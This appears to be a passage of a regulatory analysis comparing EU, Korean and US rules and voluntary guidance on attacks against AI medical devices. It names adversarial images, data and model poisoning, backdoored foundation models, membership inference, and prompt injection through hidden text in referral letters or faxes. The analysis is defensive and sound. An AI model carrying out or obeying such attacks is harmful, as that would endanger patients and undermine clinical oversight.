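Generative devices may reach the market before new guidance does. In 2026 the FDA gave at least two of them Breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* identifies them as Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Both draft preliminary reports from chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. Because they analyse images, they do not qualify for the decision-support exemption. If either company applies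 for authorisation before new guidance appears, it will find no advice on prompt injection in the February 2026 cybersecurity guidance or in the draft's list of seven risks.

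## European Union and Korea: device law and AI law

An AI-enabled medical device sold in the European Union is subject to two laws. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers medical devices of every kind, from bandages to pacemakers, and the AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems in every industry. Unlike section 524B in the United States, the AI Act explicitly mentions attacks on the learned model. But that part of the Act does not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and a reform now before the European Parliament could stop it from ever applying to them directly.

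### Information security in device law

The Medical Device Regulation's security duties are in Annex I, a list of general safety and performance requirements. Section 17.2 requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking into account verification, validation and risk management, "including information security". Section 17.4 requires them to set out the minimum hardware, network characteristics and IT security measures that the software needs, including protection against unauthorised access.

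For the mammogram software, section 17.4 requires the manufacturer to set conditions for the hospital, such as a supported operating system and restricted logins, which make it harder to alter a scan on its way to the software. Only section 17.2 could cover the model itself, through the phrase "state of the art". An assessor could argue that researchers have known about adversarial examples for over a decade, so a competent developer tests for them. The manufacturer could reply that the state of the art is what the recognised standards describe, and that the general standards don't include such a test.

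The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of representatives of the member states, interprets these sections in its December 2019 cybersecurity guidance, MDCG 2019-16. According to Jung and Son, the guidance protects confidentiality, integrity and availability within the ISO 14971 process. Their AI-specific notes on the EU all come from a later document. A manufacturer could treat an altered scan as a loss of integrity, but neither Jung and Son nor Atmaca and colleagues report any measure in the guidance designed for a learned model. Atmaca and colleagues want the guidance to include attacks on the model.

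The group has since acknowledged, in the question-and-answer document MDCG 2025-6, that the device regulations cover risks from medical software but "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems" (MDCG, 2025). This supports much of what Atmaca and colleagues found, although the document is not binding and does not represent the European Commission's official position.

### The attacks named in the AI Act

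Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Article 15(5) requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also lists five AI-specific problems that the manufacturer's technical measures must address "where appropriate". The medical examples in the table are illustrations.

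| Item in Article 15(5) | Meaning | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data | Mislabelled X-rays added to an archive before retraining |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating pre-trained components used in training | A backdoor in a foundation model that many companies build on |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | Faint noise that hides a cancer from mammogram software |
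| Confidentiality attacks | Not defined, but the Act's preamble mentions membership inference | Working out that a patient's scan was in the training data |
| Model flaws | Not defined, presumably weaknesses in the model itself | A classifier that relies on faint patterns an attacker can reverse |

This list is better than the FDA draft's list of seven risks because it does not mix attacks with ordinary faults such as drift. It also covers privacy attacks, which the FDA's cybersecurity guidance mostly leaves to other laws.

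The Act does not name prompt injection, but its wording on adversarial examples probably covers it, because a hidden line in a referral letter is an input designed to make a model err. False inputs, such as a CT scan from which someone has removed a tumour, are harder to classify, because the model makes no mistake about the image it receives. They would have to fall under the general duty to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities, such as an unencrypted link to the archive. A dermatologist who alters a photograph before uploading it may not be an "unauthorised third party", although the item on adversarial examples does not depend on who made them. Nobody has had to settle these questions for medical devices, because the duty is not yet in force for them.

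The measures must aim to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. Adversarial training alone would therefore probably be insufficient, since it does not detect attacks or respond to them. But like the FDA's draft, the Act does not specify how strong an attack the measures must address or what failure rate is acceptable. It requires only that the measures suit the circumstances and the risks.

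### Which devices count as high-risk

A medical device is high-risk under the AI Act if it meets two conditions. The AI system must be a medical device itself or a safety component of one, and device law must require a notified body to assess it. The second condition decides most cases:

| Device | Notified body involved? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, the lowest risk class, with some exceptions such as sterile devices | No | No |
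| Classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| Made by a hospital for its own use, under the device law exemption | No | No |

Most medical AI is at least class IIa, according to MDCG. Device law now puts software in that class or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, as AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains. The mammogram software and an app that recommends insulin doses would both be high-risk.

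A hospital that trains its own X-ray model and uses it only in-house can avoid Article 15 entirely. This gap is notable because Abtahi and colleagues have warned about models developed in-house. MDCG says further guidance on in-house devices will follow.

Software that is not a medical device cannot become high-risk by this route. Annex III of the Act separately lists other high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients. However, a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor uses to summarise letters may fall outside both groups.

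### One file and one assessment

MDCG 2025-6 encourages manufacturers to keep a single set of technical documents for both laws and to add the AI Act's requirements to their existing risk management and quality systems. The notified body then checks compliance with both laws in one assessment.

On cybersecurity, MDCG tells manufacturers to protect "AI specific assets", such as the training data and the trained model, along with the IT systems around them. They should secure stored and transmitted data, prevent unauthorised access and poisoning, and detect and respond to incidents. The answer does not mention adversarial examples or membership inference, and refers to Article 15 for AI-specific vulnerabilities. Its advice is therefore mostly about protecting things the manufacturer owns, such as the training data and the model file, which an adversarial mammogram does not alter.

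The AI Act requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, and the tests must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 15. A manufacturer could therefore be expected to set a limit before testing, for example that the software may miss no more than a certain percentage of cancers under a specified attack. MDCG does not state this explicitly, and the manufacturer would still choose the attack and the percentage.

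Hospitals would also learn more than American buyers do, because Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the manufacturer tested the system. Hospitals could use this information to compare two products only if the manufacturers had tested them with similar attacks.

For class IIa and IIb devices, a notified body examines the technical documents of representative products, and MDCG confirms that the same sampling applies to the AI Act's requirements. A company with several imaging products in one category might have only one of its attack tests reviewed. This is a weakness because a good result for one classifier is weak evidence about another trained on different patients. Sampling makes sense for devices that share a design and a production line.

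Repairs could become easier, because changes that the manufacturer planned in advance and the notified body has already assessed do not require a new assessment. A manufacturer might plan to retrain a model against newly published attacks, with fixed limits on how much accuracy it may lose on ordinary images. However, MDCG describes this option for devices that continue to learn after sale, so it is less clear whether it covers a fixed model that engineers retrain occasionally.

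The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A log that included a digital fingerprint of every image the software received could help investigators detect tampering. MDCG suggests nothing this specific and discusses the logs mainly as a way to trace performance and bias.

### August 2028, with exceptions

The dates in MDCG 2025-6 are outdated because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Medical devices fall under Annex I, so the duties will apply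 to them a year later than originally planned.

Many devices will not have to comply even then. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a device model before the duties apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This gives manufacturers a reason not to fix a fragile classifier, because retraining it to resist attacks might count as a significant change and make the device subject to all the new duties.

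The amendment also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. Limiting the requirements on attacks in Article 15(5) would be hard to justify, because device law contains no equivalent. The amendment's preamble lists vulnerability to attacks by third parties among the AI-specific risks for which the Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two kinds of law.

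Notified bodies already designated under device law may assess high-risk AI systems, under certain conditions, for 18 months after the amendment entered into force. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties apply to devices, so a body that wants to continue will need a designation under the AI Act. Checking an attack test takes machine learning expertise that a body used to assessing devices such as infusion pumps may not have.

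### The proposal to move devices out

On 16 December 2025, the Commission had proposed simplifying device law, which opened a second route to changing the rules. In *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Amand-Eeckhout (2026) explains that an evaluation had attributed unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks to the current law.

The proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Products in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as their own product law. After the move, those requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The Commission could add similar requirements to device law through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers that a law grants it.

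Members of Parliament considered the same move during negotiations on the Digital Omnibus. In March 2026 the campaign group Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without any meaningful high-risk obligations. The industry association MedTech Europe disagreed, arguing in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that Parliament had chosen not to delete or weaken those requirements for medical devices. The final agreement moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

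The device reform still contains the same change. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform. The committee supports removing requirements duplicated between the AI Act and device law, and asks the Commission to propose tailored rules for AI devices through delegated acts, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states also have to agree, so for now Article 15 is due to apply to devices in August 2028.

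### Duplication or protection?

Manufacturers say that device law is already rigorous. In its *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the association MedTech Europe argues that adding the AI Act's duties makes compliance more complex without raising standards, and could delay patients' access to new technology. In October, the health commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, said that putting all the AI rules for devices into device law would make them clearer and more coherent, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate*.

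The strongest reply comes from TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, the association points out that the Commission would have to write new acts to restore requirements the AI Act already contains, which would add bureaucracy rather than reduce it. It adds that nobody knows how much the Commission would restore. The association has an interest in the outcome because its members earn money from testing, but it is right about the uncertainty.

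Industry's complaint about paperwork is fair, since both laws require a quality system, risk management, technical documents and monitoring after sale, and even a combined file takes work. The complaint is much weaker for attacks on the model. The Medical Device Regulation requires information security in general terms, and the member states' experts say that it does not explicitly cover AI-specific risks. Dropping Article 15(5) would remove the only binding EU provision that explicitly requires device manufacturers to deal with adversarial examples.

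Moving the duty into device law could still produce a better rule. Article 15 has to work for recruitment software as well as software that reads mammograms, whereas a delegated act could specify realistic changes to a scan or a glucose reading and require manufacturers to test against them. The reform would make things worse if the Commission left attacks out or took years to act. Lawmakers addressed this risk for machinery by requiring the Commission to carry over the relevant AI Act requirements by 2 August 2028. A similar requirement for medical devices would address much of the critics' concern.

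A less prominent part of the reform could also exempt some software from Article 15. AboutPharma reports that the Commission wants to revise the classification rule so that software used to inform or guide care in non-serious situations falls into class I. Manufacturers would declare compliance themselves, without a notified body, so the software would not be high-risk. Article 15 would then not apply even if medical devices stayed in Section A. Arnold & Porter do not expect Parliament's draft amendments to expand class I significantly beyond that.

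The classification would depend on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output influences care. Neither factor measures how easily someone could manipulate the software. A class I program that summarises letters about minor complaints could be easier to attack than a class III device that accepts data only from its own sensor, though a successful attack on the program would usually do less harm.

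### The missing European standard

Developers need a standard before they can apply Article 15 like an ordinary engineering requirement. Joint Technical Committee 21 of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing standards for the AI Act, including a draft on cybersecurity numbered prEN 18282. Compliance with that standard will give a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites the finished version in the EU's Official Journal.

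The standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council gave this as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. In a March 2026 consultation reply, MedTech Europe (2026) argued that even August 2028 was not realistic for its industry. The association has an interest in more time, but the schedule is tight. In the 20 months between December 2026 and August 2028, the committee has to finish the standard, manufacturers have to test and perhaps retrain their models, and notified bodies have to review the results.

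A cybersecurity standard for all high-risk AI is unlikely to set a limit on how many grey levels an attacker may change in a mammogram. It could specify how manufacturers should choose that limit, which kinds of attack they should test, and whether to include attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence. Even this would be an improvement, since published studies use such different limits. More specific requirements could come later, because the amended AI Act requires the Commission to request standards that combine the Act with individual product laws.

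The Cyber Resilience Act is a general EU law on the security of products with digital elements. High-risk AI products that comply with it count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that their declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, so their manufacturers have to show compliance with Article 15 directly.

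### Korea's two guidelines

Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety has already issued two guidelines for manufacturers applying for a licence, but they contain less about attacks than Article 15 does. The guidelines are formally non-binding, but in practice manufacturers have to follow them to get a licence. The details here come from Jung and Son.

The premarket cybersecurity guideline is a checklist with six areas:

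- identification and authentication
- control of use
- system integrity
- data confidentiality
- timely response to events
- availability of resources

The ministry took most of the items from IMDRF advice and two international technical documents, one written for industrial control systems. The applicant must address every item or justify leaving it out, using evidence such as the risk file or the design documents. This makes omissions visible, an advantage over guidance that leaves the manufacturer to think of each threat.

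For AI-based devices, the guideline adds the concept of "AI security". The manufacturer must either add cybersecurity requirements or select suitable items from the checklist for extra verification. Jung and Son found no other AI-specific elements in the guideline. One company could attack its classifier with PGD and report the results. Another could choose system integrity and check more carefully that nobody has replaced the model file. Both could say they had followed the instruction, but only the first would have learned how its model responds to an altered image.

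The second guideline, from January 2025, covers medical devices that use generative AI, including language models and models that also process images. Neither the EU nor the United States had finished an equivalent when Jung and Son made their comparison. For security, the guideline refers applicants to the general checklist. It also recommends that they adapt their risk management to generative AI and explicitly identify threats unique to it.

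Its examples of hazards include invented or inconsistent answers, poor or outdated data, bias, overconfident users and systems that change as they learn. These are mostly accidental failures, and none of the examples Jung and Son list is a deliberate attack. Incorrect data could result from poisoning, but it could equally result from a clerical error.

Suppose a company applies for a licence for a language model that reads referral letters and suggests treatments. Under the guideline, a team that knows about prompt injection has good reason to list hidden instructions as a threat unique to generative AI and to test for them. But a team that works only from the guideline's examples could complete its hazard list without considering that someone might write a letter to deceive the model.

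## New guidance written for machine learning in medicine

In 2025 and 2026, two standards bodies, a research organisation and an American industry council published voluntary guidance that could help teams unfamiliar with attacks such as hidden instructions and adversarial images. Only some of the documents describe particular attacks.

### A short report on machine-learning threats

The most specialised of these documents is AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (2025), known as CR515. According to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *AAMI CR515:2025*, it is limited to threats that are unique to machine learning or affect machine-learning devices differently. It covers the device's life from data collection through design and deployment to use and maintenance.

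CR515 supplements SW96, AAMI's general standard for managing device security. A supplement is sensible because a team using SW96 has to think of an attack before it can rate it. However, AAMI sells the report, and neither the report's public scope statement nor ANSI's summary names particular attacks or describes a test. Manufacturers now have a security document written for learned models, but the summaries don't indicate that it settles how to measure a model's resistance to attack.

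AAMI's Artificial Intelligence Committee, then co-chaired by Jesse Ehrenfeld and Pat Baird of Philips, wrote CR515 as a "consensus report", a format for urgent and narrow topics. AAMI (2026) explains that the committee chose this format over a longer technical report or a full standard because the threats were developing quickly.

A consensus report is faster to produce than a standard, but it has the disadvantage of needing less review and approval. Eric Henry, a quality consultant, told Arnett for an article in the trade magazine *24×7* that CR515 is a valuable list of considerations but does not make clear how they fit into existing software design controls. Two manufacturers could therefore apply the same advice about data at different times, one before collecting its training images and the other after finishing the model. IEC 62304 and IEC 81001-5-1 connect security tasks to the stages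 of software development. Henry would use IEC 81001-5-1 as the basis and add CR515 where it applies. AAMI has no immediate plans to turn the report into a standard.

The FDA included CR515 in its Recognition List 065, which took effect on 19 February 2026, and AAMI announced the recognition on 24 March. A manufacturer can now declare in a premarket submission that it conforms to CR515 instead of justifying its own approach. CR515 is still voluntary, but Henry expects that manufacturers will have to show they have considered it. He has seen FDA officials copy text from other recognised standards into letters about deficient submissions. This is one consultant's experience, but it fits Hogan Lovells' report that reviewers already ask more questions about AI security.

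### Machine learning in the risk file

ISO/TS 24971-2 was still awaiting publication when Atmaca and colleagues published their review in March 2026. ISO (2026) published it in June. The guide explains how manufacturers can apply ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risk, to devices that use machine learning. It adds no new process or requirements.

The final draft from ISO (2026) lists information security among its topics, along with data management, bias and model training. It recommends that the risk management team include someone with IT knowledge, who can identify security controls for devices connected to the internet or to other equipment. It also recommends including someone who understands how developers build models. Both are sensible choices, but if neither person has studied attacks on models, the team could still leave the altered mammogram out of the risk file.

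NSF, a certification and consulting organisation, reviewed the published text in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). It considers the text's table of hazards the most valuable part. The table has 15 rows on data quality, overfitting, bias, data storage, excessive trust in the device, problems with the algorithm, functionality and diagnostic information. Most of these headings suggest accidents rather than attacks. A manufacturer could record poisoned labels under data quality, but it could also fill in that row with only clerical errors. NSF expects the table to serve as a benchmark for hazard analyses, so its emphasis on accidents could influence many risk files.

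According to NSF, the specification identifies concerns for manufacturers but rarely specifies how much they matter or how to measure them. For example, it mentions thresholds for detecting drift but doesn't develop them. It is therefore unlikely to set a maximum failure rate under attack.

One rule in the final draft would nevertheless improve attack tests. Manufacturers should set a device's acceptance criteria at the start of development, so that test results cannot influence them. The rule covers performance in general, but a manufacturer could apply it to the perturbation budget and the acceptable error rate under attack.

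The advice on monitoring after sale could help with poisoning. NSF reads the specification as expecting manufacturers to plan when to retrain a model and when to return to an earlier version, and to track versions of the device, model, training data and test data. If a manufacturer discovered that someone had mislabelled X-rays in an archive, it could use those records to identify which versions of the model were trained on the images and which earlier version was not.

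The specification does not apply to devices that use language models or other generative AI, so it offers no guidance on prompt injection to the developer of a program that summarises referral letters. NSF calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky", because language models fit the specification's definition of machine learning. A classifier built on a foundation model, like the pathology classifiers that Wang and colleagues attacked, could arguably be either covered or excluded. Its manufacturer would have to decide which, and defend the decision in the risk file.

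### From a system diagram to a list of attacks

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has published more explicit advice on attacks. In *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*, Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues (2026) discuss cloud computing, machine learning and encryption that can withstand quantum computers. They interviewed manufacturers, hospitals, consultants and security companies. They wrote this discussion paper under a government contract, but it does not represent official policy.

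Chase and colleagues mention all four attack families. They do not work through an example, but a manufacturer could apply their advice to mammogram software in this order:

1. Draw the whole system, including the scanner, the hospital's archive, the company's cloud service and the model. Mark each trust boundary, where data passes from one party's control to another's.
2. List the data at every stage of the model's life: the raw scans, the labelled training images, the test images, the finished parameters and the mammograms that arrive in use.
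3. Work out what an attacker could do to each of these. Someone could poison the labels, alter a mammogram between the archive and the cloud, or use the model's scores to find out whose scans were in the training data.
4. Choose controls, such as restricting who can change the training data and giving each component only the access it needs.
5. Test the model on altered images, and have specialists try to make it fail by hand.

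The last step goes beyond the minimum in the FDA's draft because testers have to attack the model itself. Chase and colleagues suggest automated tests to find more obvious problems and expert testers to find odd behaviour that automation would miss. They don't specify how strong the attacks should be or what failure rate is acceptable. They acknowledge that new defences may have no solid guarantee or readily available measure of success.

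A manufacturer also has to decide whether the model should keep learning after sale. A locked model learns only during development, so engineers can test each version on a fixed set of images before release. An adaptive model continues to learn from new data while in use. Chase and colleagues warn that these updates may skip important checks and give attackers more chances to introduce poisoned data. A locked model is probably safer for mammogram software, where avoiding missed cancers matters more than updating quickly.

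Training in the cloud adds another risk, because an attacker who tampered with the training could affect every device that later contained the model. To show how far a cloud failure can spread, Chase and colleagues cite a ransomware attack that did not involve machine learning. It hit the cloud services of Elekta, a supplier of cancer treatment systems, and affected treatment at over 170 facilities.

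Some of the paper's reasoning applies better to language models than to image classifiers. Chase and colleagues emphasise that AI can give different answers to the same input, which makes its errors hard to reproduce. A typical image classifier gives the same score every time it receives the same file. An adversarial mammogram that works once will therefore keep working on that version of the model, though the error is hard to explain.

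They also equate data poisoning with contamination between training and test data, although the two problems need different checks. Keeping the two sets separate prevents a manufacturer from testing a model on cases it was trained on, but someone could still add mislabelled X-rays to the training set.

### Using the ATLAS catalogue

The third step above is hard for a team that does not already know the attacks. For details, Chase and colleagues refer manufacturers to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. ATLAS organises these by tactic (the attacker's aim) and technique (the method for achieving it). It complements ATT&CK, MITRE's better-known catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

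A threat-model template shows how a team might use it. The template is part of the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), which is for American hospitals and other health organisations. It matches threats to ATLAS codes and gives a medical example of each. These are the main entries:

| Threat | ATLAS code in the template | Medical example |
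|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoning | AML.T0020 | Corrupted clinical data enters the training set |
| Evasion | AML.T0015 | An altered radiology image causes a missed finding |
| Model inversion | AML.T0024 | Someone reconstructs patient data from the model's outputs |
| Model extraction | AML.T0044 | Someone copies a clinical model by sending it queries |
| Supply-chain compromise | AML.T0010 | A backdoor in a foundation model affects a clinical product |
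| Indirect prompt injection | None | A clinical document contains text that manipulates a language model |

The team then rates each threat's likelihood and impact as low, medium or high, lists the controls against it and estimates the remaining risk. For the altered mammogram, the impact would probably be high because the software could miss a cancer. The controls might include signed images and adversarial training.

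A team could reasonably use the exploitability rating from SW96 in place of likelihood. It should measure the remaining risk by attacking the model with its controls in place. Otherwise, it could list "adversarial training" as a control and lower its risk estimate without knowing how much the training had helped.

### Rating a system before buying it

The template's publisher, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, is a coalition of private health organisations that advises the US government. Its cybersecurity group has almost 500 members. 24x7 reports that the group formed an AI task group of 115 organisations in October 2024. The task group previewed its work in the council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews for A.I. Cybersecurity Guidance* (2025) and published two guides the following spring, neither of which hospitals have to follow.

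The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), the first guide, covers products from outside suppliers. Under the guide, a hospital first asks whether it needs AI, then rates the harm a failure could cause.

| Impact | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Failure would not affect patient care | Word prediction |
| Medium | Supports decisions, while people review every output | Decision support in which clinicians decide |
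| High | Substantially influences important decisions | Automated recommendations for medication doses |
| Critical | May make decisions affecting life or safety with little or no human involvement | An AI-controlled insulin pump |

A hospital could reasonably rate mammogram software as medium, since a radiologist makes the final decision. The second guide recommends test attacks only for models rated high or critical, so the software could enter use without any test of how it responds to altered images.

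The medium rating depends on people catching the errors, but the CT-GAN and neurocritical care experiments suggest that human review is a weak safeguard against deliberate manipulation. A hospital should therefore also consider what would happen if the manipulation deceived the reviewer. Doing so could move some diagnostic software into a higher category.

The first guide leaves models that a hospital develops itself to a separate governance framework. For outside products, it warns that suppliers fail to report some AI-specific risks, including leaks of training data and attacks that infer information from a model. Although its authors include employees of several device manufacturers, the guide is fairly tough on suppliers and also criticises one-sided contracts that shift risk to hospitals.

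Buyers and suppliers also need to agree on what terms mean. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes AI Cybersecurity Governance Framework* (2026) warns that inconsistent terminology creates risk in purchasing and contracts, and refers to a shared glossary. A hospital and its supplier could easily understand "robust" differently, for example.

### Testing a system in the hospital

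The second guide, which contains the threat-model template, covers the security of AI throughout its use. It distinguishes what a hospital "must", "should" and "may" do. These words have no legal force, but a hospital that adopts the guide should turn every "must" into an internal rule.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends red teaming for systems rated high or critical. Testers act as attackers and try to manipulate outputs with altered inputs, inject prompts and extract patient data. Testing should take place before the system enters use, after significant changes to the model and at least once a year. The hospital can use its own staff, hire specialists or require an independent report from the supplier. Small hospitals should focus on getting the supplier's report and testing their own connections to the system.

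This division of work is realistic because a hospital usually cannot see a commercial model's parameters, which a white-box attack requires. But the guide tells hospitals to define their own minimum security criteria before a system enters use, and it sets no limit for changes to an image or for the failure rate. Few hospitals could choose these limits for a mammogram classifier, but hospitals could at least require the supplier to state the limits it used.

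In Arnett's article, Henry also suggests asking suppliers which threats they modeled, what they assumed about incoming data, what the device logs, how they test updates, and what happens if the model behaves differently after an update. A supplier that assumed every mammogram would be genuine should have to say so when answering.

Under the guide, unmitigated security risks that could endanger patients disqualify a system, whatever its clinical benefit. Taken literally, this rule would be very strict, because almost every image classifier has a weakness that no known defence fully removes. Its effect therefore depends largely on what counts as mitigation. The guide then softens the rule by recommending that hospitals weigh benefit against risk, including other safeguards and how much they need the system. This is more workable, but two hospitals could reach opposite decisions from the same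 test report.

### Suppliers, hidden text and patient data

Hospitals can do less about poisoning, because it usually happens before they receive the model. The guide calls for version hashes and digital signatures to verify a model before deployment. These checks can show that someone replaced the file on its way from the supplier, but not that the training data was poisoned.

For systems rated high or critical, hospitals should therefore also require an AI bill of materials, which lists the foundation model, its version and provider, and summarises the fine-tuning data. The guide recommends telling the hospital's board how many clinical systems depend on the same foundation model.

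For federated learning on patient data, the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends differential privacy or secure aggregation, which combines the hospitals' updates so that the organiser cannot see any individual update. Like the multi-party computation in the FDA's draft, secure aggregation protects patients' privacy but makes poisoning harder to notice.

The guide's advice on prompt injection is its most specific. It lists faxes, clinical notes, intake forms and outside records as routes for hidden instructions, and requires controls that include cleaning the input, checking the output and keeping instructions separate from data. Language models cannot reliably keep instructions and data separate, so the guide is more realistic elsewhere, where it states that a combination of controls can help reduce the risk.

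The guide's rules for agents may offer better protection because they could still work after an injection succeeds. A person should approve clinical orders, changes to the medical record and messages to patients, though the guide relaxes this for some routine actions by medium-risk agents. An agent that drafts notes should not hold credentials for ordering medicines. The hospital must also be able to stop an agent partway through a series of actions, and should test this at least once a year.

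On privacy attacks, the guide recommends testing whether a model reveals its training data. It also recommends limiting the number of queries and watching for unusual patterns, mainly to stop people from copying a model. These limits would help less against membership inference, because an attacker interested in one patient may need to submit only that patient's record.

Incident records could improve too. Hospitals should keep every version of a model they have used, along with logs of its outputs and the clinicians' decisions. After an attack, they should work out which patients and decisions it affected, and over what period. Such records would give investigators much more information than a report labelled "computer software problem". However, the guide lists unexplained changes in the pattern of a model's outputs as one warning sign of manipulation, and a single altered mammogram would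 not noticeably change that pattern.

### What American hospitals have to do

TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance tackles third-party AI risk* notes that HIPAA requires hospitals to protect patient data with technical and administrative safeguards against cyber risks, but that the law dates from 1996, long before hospitals widely used AI. HIPAA's Security Rule protects electronic health information from improper alteration as well as disclosure. It therefore plausibly covers tampering with an archived mammogram, but it does not require a hospital to test how a model would respond to the altered image.

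Section 524B applies to device manufacturers, not to the hospitals that buy from them, but the governance guide puts it in brackets after the HIPAA rules, as if they were the same law.

The health department's security goals are voluntary. *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from ASPR, the department's preparedness agency, emphasises stronger logins, equipment inventories, prompt patching and incident response plans. These measures help protect the archive but not the model.

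The Coalition for Health AI (2026), a non-profit that works with hospitals and insurers, is due to publish more advice at the end of 2026. Its planned playbooks mainly address attackers who use powerful AI models to break into hospitals faster, rather than attackers who manipulate a hospital's own AI.

Hospitals can apply this advice only to systems their security teams know about. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports a survey in which 72 per cent of 250 health security and AI officials said that staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. The survey was for Imprivata, which sells security products, so the figure may overstate the problem.

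### Coverage of the four attack families

The table compares the documents by whether they name an attack, describe how to test for or control it, and set an acceptable level of failure. "Outline" means a document describes tests or controls but leaves the details to the reader. The entries for CR515 and ISO/TS 24971-2 are based on their public descriptions, which do not list individual attacks.

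| Attack family | AAMI CR515 | ISO/TS 24971-2 | MITRE paper | Council's governance guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Not named | Not named | Named; outline of tests | Named; outline of tests and when to run them |
| Poisoning | Not named | Not named | Named; outline of controls | Named; outline of controls |
| Prompt injection | Not named | Language models excluded | Named; outline of tests and controls | Named; outline of tests and controls |
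| Privacy attacks | Not named | Not named | Named; general data protection only | Named; outline of tests and controls |
| Acceptable level of failure | None stated | None stated | None | Left to each hospital |
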